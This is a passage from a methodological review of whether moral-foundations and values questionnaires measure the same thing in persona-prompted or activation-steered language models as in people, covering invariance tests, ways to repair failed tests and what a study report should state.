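The Nordic persona also raised Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check on the reversed scale from about 30 to 98 per cent. Andersen and Dichas link this to the warning by Peereboom and colleagues that a questionnaire may not measure the same trait in a model as in people. The increase also means that the questionnaire worked differently in Qwen3-8B with and without the persona, so the change in its scores can't be read simply as a change in its values.

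Two other personas named moral concerns directly. One was devoted to protecting vulnerable people and treating everyone fairly, and the other to loyalty, tradition and respect for institutions. The researchers added the difference between the two personas' average binding scores to the difference between their average individualizing scores. Out of a possible 60 points, the total was 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. It was below 2 for two of the models that failed the attention check.

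These large effects show that the three attentive models can follow such a persona, but the prompts share vocabulary with the questionnaire, and this overlap may have shifted some intercepts. For example, the second persona valued loyalty to family, and one MFQ item states that people should be loyal to their family members.

### Activation steering moved several foundations at once

Andersen and Dichas also tried activation steering. They added the direction from betrayal to loyalty at layer 15, multiplied by 5 to steer towards loyalty and by −5 to steer towards betrayal. The table gives Gemma 4's scores on the normal scale.

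| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised authority and purity at least as much as loyalty itself. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered loyalty but raised it slightly. It still moved the model much closer to the average Norwegian, reducing d² by 65 per cent, mainly because care and fairness fell from near the top of the scale.

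The Qwen3 models did worse. With the loyalty direction, their five foundation scores became almost identical. With directions for the individualizing and binding clusters, Qwen3-14B's scores fell to about 8.8 and 7.0 points, close to the minimum of 6, and its d² rose from 9.0 to 31.5 and 38.4. Answers this uniform would have almost no variation from which to estimate loadings.

This was a limited test of activation steering. The researchers used one pair of sentences for each direction and the same layer in every model, and they chose the steering strength using only NorMistral-7B. Averaging over many pairs and choosing the layer and strength separately for each model might work better.

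### Political personas

In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ to 12 open-weight models with a liberal, moderate or conservative persona, or with no persona. Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times in each of these four conditions, with every question in a separate prompt. Münker compared the models' foundation scores with published averages for political groups in three human samples: 1,613 anonymous participants, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Koreans.

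On a scale from 0 to 5, liberal personas differed from human liberals by an average of .665, and conservative personas differed from human conservatives by .972. Münker concludes that prompting does not give models a coherent political ideology and that the models lean left.

The individual distances suggest that many conservative personas were too extreme. In at least eight of the 12 models, the moderate persona was closer to American conservatives than the conservative persona was. In eight models, the conservative persona was exactly .37 closer to American moderates than to liberals, and .35 closer to conservatives than to moderates. These identical differences would make sense if the personas' scores lay outside the range of all three American groups on every foundation.

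Such scores could come from exaggerated values or from a tendency to give extreme answers. The wording of the prompt may also have distorted them. Münker's example prompt offers labels from 0 to 5 but asks for a response from 1 to 5, so a model that followed the instruction could not strongly disagree with any item. People could, so the models' scores would tend to be too high on items that people reject.

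The study compares only averages, so it offers no evidence of invariance. Its models, which include Llama 2 and Mixtral, are also old.

### How much personas vary the answers

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer the 30-item MFQ as each of 100 personas. They asked each question separately, ten times, at a temperature of 0.1. A model's "susceptibility" is the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to an item, averaged over the 30 items. Its "robustness" is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers to the same item.

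Susceptibility ranged only from .66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means that repeated answers typically varied by .30 points in the three least robust models and by less than .01 in Claude. Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training, the stage that shapes a model into an assistant, because model family explained nearly all the differences. The variation between personas is more useful for invariance testing.

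That variation was smallest on fairness, where steering studies may need it most, with susceptibility between .34 and .69. The Norwegian standard deviations and alphas imply that a typical fairness item varies by about 1.1 points among people. People's answers contain random error that the personas' averages mostly lack, so the real gap is smaller. The personas still seem to differ less in their concern for fairness than people do, which would make fairness loadings harder to estimate.

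Costa and colleagues had no human sample and did not test invariance, but they released each persona's answers to each item, so other researchers could examine the factor structure. A hundred personas are few for a five-factor model of 30 items, but might be enough for a first look at one or two foundations. The researchers also dropped a persona from a model's data if the model refused to answer any question in that role, so the missing data may not be random.

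*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applied principal component analysis to answers from many models, rather than factor analysis to answers from one model's personas. Its approach can show whether models differ from one another along moral lines, but not whether the items work the same way in any of them as in people.

### Culturally grounded personas

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, created a much larger set of personas. They defined ten cultural variables, including religiosity, national pride and trust in other people, and had gpt-oss-20B write one persona for every combination of the variables' levels, 93,312 in all. A model then answered the MFQ-2 as each persona.

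The researchers did not compare these answers with people's MFQ-2 answers. Instead, they had Gemini 3 Pro rate how strongly each level of each cultural variable relates to each foundation, and used the ratings to calculate an expected moral profile for each persona. A team of anthropologists reviewed the ratings. The study's comparison with people used 36 questions from the World Values Survey, and the personas matched the answers of demographic groups fairly well (.79 to .81, where 1 is a perfect match).

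Loyalty scores followed national pride most closely, and purity scores followed religiosity. Care and equality scores hardly changed with the cultural variables. This fits the low variation in fairness that Costa and colleagues found, and again suggests that broad cultural descriptions are a poor way to create differences in care or fairness.

Greco and colleagues applied a linear correction to the expected scores before choosing which cultural variables best predicted each foundation. The correction removes any constant difference between expected and actual scores and any difference in their spread, so good agreement afterward would not show that the uncorrected scores matched the actual ones in level or spread.

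The sample would also be awkward for a factor analysis. The researchers used every combination of levels, so religiosity and national pride are unrelated across the personas. Among the Norwegians, loyalty and purity scores correlated at .64. If the personas' purity scores depend mainly on religiosity and their loyalty scores on national pride, the two scores could be much less correlated than in people simply because of the design.

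### Estimating the answers of 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) is the largest comparison with human MFQ-2 answers. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer every item (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). They repeated each question ten times and compared the models' estimates with data from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's age and sex distribution.

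Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, measured the models' overall error as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences on the six foundations. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this measure ignores how people's scores vary together. The models tended to overestimate moral concern, including care and authority, in Western countries and to underestimate it elsewhere. They underestimated equality and purity in most countries. Zewail and colleagues describe the errors as especially large for the Middle East.

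The researchers also surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations, so the language of the prompts did not explain the pattern. The published summaries report differences between averages and mention no invariance test.

Part of this study does not need a test of invariance between people and the models, because the models were predicting other people's answers. A prediction of the average answer in Nigeria can be checked against the actual average, whatever the answer means. Invariance would have mattered if the researchers had asked a model to answer as a Nigerian and treated its answers as a measure of its own steered values.

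Invariance between countries matters for the conclusion that models misestimate how much people value purity. In the 19-country test of the MFQ-2, purity had by far the most unequal intercepts. If people in one country agree more readily with a purity item than equally concerned people elsewhere, a model could estimate their concern correctly and still predict too low an answer. The errors for care are easier to interpret because only about 5 per cent of the intercepts for care differed.

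## What to do when a test fails

When a steered language model fails the metric or scalar test, a researcher can repair the factor model or settle for a weaker comparison. Each repair replaces the assumption that all items work the same way in people and in the model with an assumption about which items differ, or by how much. The questionnaire answers alone can rarely confirm the new assumption, so two reasonable repairs can give very different results.

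### Freeing some items

The most common repair is partial invariance, in which the researcher keeps the loadings and intercepts of some items equal across groups and lets the others differ. Leitgöb and colleagues trace the idea to Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén (1989) and require at least two equal items per factor. Researchers call the equal items anchors because they alone give the groups a common unit and zero point. The freed items still help measure the factor within each group, but their average answers no longer affect the estimated difference between groups.

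No test can check a single anchor. Constraining its loading and intercept to be equal across groups only sets the unit and zero point, so the model fits exactly as well as the configural model. A second anchor adds one degree of freedom at each step, which is enough to test whether the two anchors are consistent, but both could still be biased by the same amount.

The choice of anchor can determine the result. In the earlier example, three fairness items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 in both groups. The steered model's average answer is 0.9 points above people's on item 1 and equal to theirs on the other two. Item 1's intercept caused the gap by assumption, but a researcher with real data would see only the averages.

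| Anchor | Estimated difference in factor means | Steered intercept, item 1 (people: 4.2) | Steered intercept, item 2 (people: 4.4) | Steered intercept, item 3 (people: 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | 4.2 | 3.61 | 2.99 |
| Item 2 | 0 / 0.7 = 0 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Item 3 | 0 / 0.9 = 0 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

If item 1 is the anchor, steering raised the model's concern for fairness by more than one human standard deviation, and something lowered its answers to items 2 and 3. If item 2 or item 3 is the anchor, steering changed only the answers to item 1. Both explanations fit the averages perfectly, and the covariances don't help in choosing between them because they don't depend on the intercepts.

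Most researchers would free item 1, since that requires one unequal intercept instead of two. This choice assumes that most of the items are unbiased, which can be false. Suppose all six items of a scale load at 0.8 and a persona's wording raises the answers to four of them by 0.4 points. Those four items are all consistent with a factor difference of 0.5, so the two unaffected items look biased and the researcher frees them.

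Evidence from outside the factor model can help. If item 1 shares a phrase with the persona, the researcher can reword either text and run the model again. If the gap disappears, the wording probably caused it. It is also better to choose anchors, such as items that share no vocabulary with the steering text, before seeing the results. If several choices remain plausible, it is more honest to report the range of results they produce, which in this example runs from 0 to 1.125.

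Researchers often let software suggest which parameters to free, one at a time, according to how much each would improve the fit. This search can pick up chance differences. Researchers can easily run the model again to check the choice on a new steered sample, but they should also hold back part of the human sample for the same check.

Simulation studies have produced mixed results on how well partial invariance works. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few that found it insufficient and a later one that found it sufficient under various conditions. Most such simulations create data in which a few items differ and the rest are equal, as the method requires. They therefore provide little evidence about comparisons in which a language model uses most items differently from people.

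### Alignment

Asparouhov and Muthén (2014), in *Multiple-Group Factor Analysis Alignment*, introduced alignment, the method the MFQ-2's developers used. Alignment needs no anchors. It starts from the configural model, then searches for the factor means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. The penalty for each remaining difference grows roughly with the square root of its size, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than several smaller ones that sum to the same amount.

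The three-item example shows how much the choice of penalty matters. The table gives the total penalty for the remaining intercept differences, first using square roots and then using squares.

| Assumed difference in factor means | Remaining intercept differences (absolute) | Total penalty, square roots | Total penalty, squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.37 | 0.60, 0.26, 0.33 | 1.86 | 0.54 |
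| 1.125 | 0, 0.79, 1.01 | 1.89 | 1.65 |

The square-root penalty is lowest at a factor difference of 0, which treats item 1 as an outlier. The squared penalty is lowest at 0.37, which spreads the discrepancy over all three items. Alignment therefore gives the right answer here, but for the same reason as the majority vote. It would also fail in the six-item example.

Alignment is most useful for comparing many countries. *What to do when scalar invariance fails* notes that tests of equality usually fail in such comparisons. Alignment always returns an estimate, and the aligned model always fits exactly as well as the configural one, so researchers cannot use fit indices to detect a bad solution.

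The usual safeguard is to count the unequal parameters. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reports that Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that up to 20 per cent was usually acceptable and later allowed more. For six items in two groups, 20 per cent of the six loadings and six intercepts is about two parameters. If a steered model differs from people on five of the six intercepts, the method's main assumption has failed.

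### Approximate Bayesian invariance

A Bayesian analysis can allow every loading and intercept to differ slightly between groups. The researcher specifies in advance how large the differences are likely to be, using a probability distribution called a prior. In an example by Leitgöb and colleagues, the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so about 95 per cent of differences should be smaller than 0.2.

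This works best when many small differences cancel out. If, among six equally good items, three steered intercepts are 0.1 too high and three are 0.1 too low, the estimated factor difference will be about right. If all six are 0.1 too high and the loadings are 0.8, the estimate will be off by 0.125.

This approach handles a single large difference badly. *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains that the prior pulls a strongly deviating group towards the average, which makes large differences harder to detect. Applying the prior above to the three intercepts in the example, with equal loadings and a very large sample, gives a factor difference of 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which would seem to rule out the true value of 0.

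The remaining difference on item 1 would be 0.60, or six standard deviations of the prior, which would be a warning sign. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a statistical check for parameters that lie outside the prior. They also recommend repeating the analysis with several priors. A researcher who widens the prior until the model fits should report how the group difference changes.

### A factor for response style

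If a general habit causes the differences, such as a preference for high numbers, the researcher can include it in the factor model:

x_j = τ_j + λ_j η + b + ε_j

Here b is the strength of the habit, which affects every item equally. On reversed items λ_j is negative, because someone who values fairness disagrees with them. If the groups differ by κ in their factor means and by β in their average b, then before rescoring the gap between them is λκ + β on an ordinary item and −λκ + β on a reversed item with an equally strong loading.

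For example, a steered model might average 0.6 points above people on ordinary items and 0.2 points above them on reversed items. Half the sum of the gaps gives β = 0.4, and half their difference gives λκ = 0.2. If the loadings are 0.8, the true factor difference is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A researcher who had only the ordinary items would have reported 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

This repair can work even when every item differs between the groups, but only if the habit affects ordinary and reversed items equally and the model understands the reversed wording as well as people do. The Schwartz and moral foundations questionnaires have no reverse-scored items, so the researcher would have to write some and give them to people too.

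Reversing the answer labels, as Andersen and Dichas did, takes less work. It can reveal a preference for high digits but not a tendency to agree with every statement, because a model with that tendency will agree under either label order.

A habit of giving socially desirable answers needs a separate term, d_j b, where d_j is a rating of how desirable it is to agree with item j. If the most desirable items also have the highest loadings, researchers cannot use the data to separate the habit from the value. This is a serious problem for fairness and care, because almost everyone considers them good.

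### Dropping items

A researcher can also remove the items that differ and compare the groups on the rest. Unlike freeing the items' parameters, removing the items leaves a shorter questionnaire whose raw averages may be comparable. The researcher has to rescore the human data on the remaining items, because published averages are based on the full scale.

Dropping items also changes what the questionnaire measures. If a fairness scale loses its items on income and wealth, it might measure only equal treatment under the law. A steered model could then match people on the shorter scale but disagree with them about redistribution, which may be what a reader wants to know about. Researchers should drop an item when they have reason to think it measures something else in one group, for example because it shares a phrase with the persona, and not merely because it worsens the fit.

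### When nearly every item differs

| Repair | Main assumption | If nearly every item differs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing items | At least two known items per factor work the same way | Fails for lack of anchors |
| Alignment | Most parameters are nearly equal and a few differ greatly | Gives an estimate, but not a reliable one |
| Approximate Bayesian invariance | Differences are small and cancel out | Can work |
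| Response-style factor | A known habit causes the differences, and some items separate it from the value | Can work |
| Dropping items | The remaining items work the same way and still cover the value | Leaves too few items |

Large differences on nearly every item are realistic for language models, because a response habit affects all the items at once. A response-style factor is then the best option, provided the questionnaire includes reversed items. Leitgöb and colleagues repeat a warning that "no method to deal with noninvariance performs magic", and none of these repairs can make the means comparable if the differences are large and have no common cause.

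### What a repaired model allows

A successful repair makes factor means comparable, but not necessarily raw scores. In the three-item example, freeing item 1 gives the correct factor difference of zero, but the raw averages still differ by 0.30 because they include that item.

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance does not support the same comparisons for ordered answer categories as for continuous answers. One reason is that random variation affects the average answer near the end of a scale. For example, suppose an item scored 1 to 6 has thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two respondents' underlying reactions both average 2.5. If those reactions vary with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, the respondents' average answers are about 5.6 and 6.0. A steered model with very consistent answers could therefore score higher than people with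 the same level of the value.

Placing one steered model among individual people requires still more. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that people from different groups with the same sum score have the same expected level of the trait only if the groups also have equal factor means and equally reliable scores. In the simplest case, the expected level is

κ + ω(s − κ)

where κ is the group's factor mean, ω is the reliability of its scores and s is the respondent's score on the factor's scale. If both groups have a mean of 0, a score of 1 implies an expected level of 0.64 when the reliability is .64 and 0.95 when it is .95.

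### The dispute over whether invariance is needed

Some survey researchers deny that a failed test rules out a comparison. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance?* (2023) that answer scales with fixed ends are a main source of failed tests between countries. On a scale from 1 to 6, answers with an average of μ can have a variance of at most (μ − 1)(6 − μ). This limit is 6.25 at an average of 3.5 but only 2.25 at 5.5. Items therefore have less room to vary together in a country with a very high average, even if people there understand them the same way as people elsewhere.

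Bratt summarises three further arguments from the same group. First, a researcher can define a value score as an index, much as total alcohol consumption is the sum of beer, wine and spirits, whether or not people who drink one also drink the others. Second, researchers should judge an index by whether it predicts what it should in theory. Third, averaging scores across a country removes most measurement error, because most of it is random.

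Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that the case for treating values as an index is too weak. They add that factor models for ordered categories already deal with averages near the end of a scale. Most importantly, they object that testing whether scores relate to other variables as expected in each country already assumes that the scores are comparable.

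*Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* supports this objection with two simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and data from the World Values Survey. Scores can have the expected associations and still be biased. For example, if some respondents favour high numbers on every questionnaire, scales that should be related will correlate partly because of that habit. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert stood by their position in *Against the Mainstream*, which presents a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that tests can fail because group means differ.

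Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that invariance is not a precondition for a valid comparison. In their view, a failed test shows only that the difference between groups varies from item to item. Medical researchers still report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others, and survey researchers can likewise average the group difference over a fixed set of items. Removing the items that cause the test to fail might remove part of what the questionnaire should measure.

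Robitzsch and Lüdtke also argue that statistics cannot identify the best repair. In the three-item example, the majority vote gives 0, least squares gives 0.37 and the raw averages differ by 0.30. Each method estimates a slightly different quantity. Robitzsch and Lüdtke are willing to fit a model with equal loadings and intercepts even when they know it is wrong, so that every item counts in the result.

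Bratt analyzed social and political trust among 546,954 respondents in 39 European countries. Country averages of the raw answers were practically indistinguishable from factor scores that allowed for unequal items, although the raw averages could make the results look too precise. Bratt concludes that simple averages can be good enough for describing countries, depending on the data. The choice of method mattered little for these items, but a bias affecting all the items could still distort both sets of results.

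### Do the arguments carry over to language models?

The argument about fixed scales also applies well to steered models. Their average answers are often near the top of the scale, which limits variance, so a failed test does not prove that they interpret the items differently. But this does not make the means comparable, and a ceiling can also hide real differences in the value, so the researcher still needs an ordinal factor model or items with more room at the top.

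The argument that averaging reduces error applies poorly to steered models. If a million people each misread an item in their own way, many of their errors cancel out. Runs of one steered model share the same weights and steering, so averaging more of them does not reduce a bias of 0.9 points on item 1.

Judging a score by what it predicts is reasonable in principle, but the current evidence is discouraging. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open-weight models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour when writing reference letters, recommending neighbourhoods and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another as theory predicts but did not match behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlation with behaviour was strongly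 negative.

The models were mostly small, and none had been steered towards particular values, so newer or steered models might do better. Still, the result illustrates the objection to relying on expected associations, because a researcher who had looked only at the correlations between the questionnaires would have concluded that the questionnaires worked.

Whether researchers can simply average over the items depends on what they want to know. The average difference is a legitimate summary of how a steered model answers these six items compared with Norwegians. But researchers who steer a model usually want to know whether its concern for fairness changed, and they can't tell that from a difference of 0.30 that comes entirely from one item.

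Robitzsch and Lüdtke still require evidence that the items mean the same thing in both groups, such as a good translation, and they think statistics alone cannot establish this. Researchers comparing two countries can at least assume that both groups are people with the kinds of attitudes and experiences the questionnaire asks about. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody has established that language models have such attitudes and experiences. They compare the problem to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse.

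The critics are therefore right that a failed test does not conclusively rule out a comparison, including one that involves models. But their main reasons for trusting human averages without a test are much weaker for language models. Anyone who claims that a steered model values fairness as much as people do should still show that the questionnaire passes the test, or give good evidence that the unequal items do not affect the conclusion.

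### How the GYROval benchmark uses the dispute

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) draws on this dispute in a benchmark of cultural values in language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. Three experts screened the scenarios, and 20 models then responded to them. A model's score on each axis is the share of its choices that favour one side. One axis runs from obedience to emancipative values, such as personal autonomy and equality, and the other from sacred to secular values.

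The researchers note that Welzel, who created the index of emancipative values behind one of their axes, rejects strict invariance, and that the index fails invariance tests between countries. They still do not treat raw scores as comparable, and ask only whether the ranking of the models stays the same when the conditions change.

The models chose the emancipative or secular option in 79.7 per cent of cases when they judged another person's behaviour, compared with 57.3 per cent when they acted on a user's behalf. Didenko and colleagues reject measurement invariance across conditions because of this difference in levels.

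They report that the ranking survived, but the evidence is uneven. Across the four roles the models could take, the average rank correlation was .65 on the emancipative axis and only .35 on the sacred–secular axis. Both exceed chance, but that is weak evidence that the ranking held. Some models in the middle of the ranking moved 9 to 14 places, and one went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis.

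A consistent bias can also produce a stable ranking. All the models saw the options in a fixed order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify, the emancipative or secular option came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore rank high in every role, topic and language. A pilot found no substantial effect of option order, but the researchers cannot verify how sensitive the pilot was and plan a new run with both orders.

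GYROval has no human data, so it cannot support claims about how models compare with people. It sets a useful example by limiting its conclusions to a weaker comparison. Human surveys often fail the scalar test, so we should be cautious about human averages, but we should still apply the test to language models.

### Weaker comparisons and what they require

Several other comparisons need less than scalar invariance between people and a steered model.

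| Comparison | What it requires | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the unsteered model | Equal loadings and intercepts with and without steering | Steering raised or lowered the value in this model |
| Order of values within a profile | Biases that are the same for every value, or smaller than the gaps between values | The model ranks its values as people do |
| Associations with other variables | Equal loadings in people and the model, and no direct effect of the other variable on single items | The value is related to age or politics as it is among people |
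| Answer distributions item by item | The same wording, language and answer format, and a suitable human sample | The model answers these items as people do |

The order of values is easier to compare than their levels because a habit that raises all answers equally leaves the order unchanged. A bias that affects only some values can still change the order, as in the earlier hedonism example. A researcher can check how large a bias would reverse two neighbouring values and give little weight to gaps smaller than that.

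Comparing associations requires more than equal loadings. Robitzsch and Lüdtke point out that a variable such as age must also affect the answers only through the factor. If a language model has learned the stereotype that older people follow family customs, giving it an older persona may directly raise its answer to one tradition item. The association between age and tradition would then be too strong in the model, even with equal loadings.

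Comparing answer distributions is the safest option because it requires no factor model. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in averages. If half of a human sample answers 2 and the other half answers 6, a language model that always answers 4 has the same average but gives an answer that nobody in the sample chose. The conclusion applies only to the items compared. Even a perfect match on all six fairness items would not show that the answers have the same source in people and in the model.

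### Invariance between steered and unsteered conditions

Invariance can also fail when a study compares one model before and after steering. The comparison cancels any constant bias, but steering can change how the model reads the items or uses the answer scale. The formula for the gap between people and a steered model therefore applies here too, with the unsteered model in place of people. For example, if a persona raises only item 1's intercept, the average score rises even though the model's concern for fairness has not changed.

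Psychologists call a similar problem in people response shift. Someone who learns more about discrimination may apply a stricter standard of fairness and rate themselves lower than before, even though they care more. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a method for repeated surveys that separates such shifts from true change by checking which loadings and intercepts changed over time.

Language models seem at least as vulnerable. In the Norwegian study, a persona that named no moral foundation made one model far more likely to pass the attention check, so it changed how the model used the questionnaire. In GYROval, one model's share of secular choices on the sacred–secular axis differed by 50 percentage points between roles, although nothing in the role told it which values to hold. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was about 10 points. A steering prompt that also changes the model's role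 could move the scores for reasons unrelated to its target.

To test for this, the researcher needs variation within each condition. One approach is to assign the same few hundred value profiles to the language model with and without a steering vector, or before and after fine-tuning. The researcher then fits a factor model to both sets of answers and tests whether the loadings and intercepts are equal. Because each profile appears twice, the factor model should let each item's two residuals correlate, as in a survey that interviews the same people twice.

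Steering by persona would put the profile and the persona in the same prompt, where they might contradict each other. It may be better to vary the persona's wording while keeping its meaning, and to check whether all the items for a value change in proportion to their loadings. If only the items that share words with the persona change, the steering has probably affected the answers more than the value.

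Passing this test supports a claim about the direction of the change. To say that the change equals half the gap between liberals and conservatives, the researcher must also show that the loadings are equal in people and the model.

### What a report should state

To judge a comparison of means between people and a steered model, a reader needs to know:

- what one row of the model data represents, how many distinct personas or value profiles there were, and how many times each was run
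- the exact steering method, item wording, language, answer order and temperature, and whether the model saw the items together or separately
- who the people in the human sample were, and whether they answered the same version of the questionnaire
- how well the factor model fitted each group alone, how the fit changed at each level of invariance, and which cut-offs the researcher chose in advance
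- which items the researcher freed, dropped or used as anchors, why, and how the result changes under other reasonable choices
- the difference in factor means with its uncertainty, alongside the difference in raw averages
- whether the items worked the same way with and without steering
- any evidence from outside the questionnaire that the model's behaviour changed in the same direction
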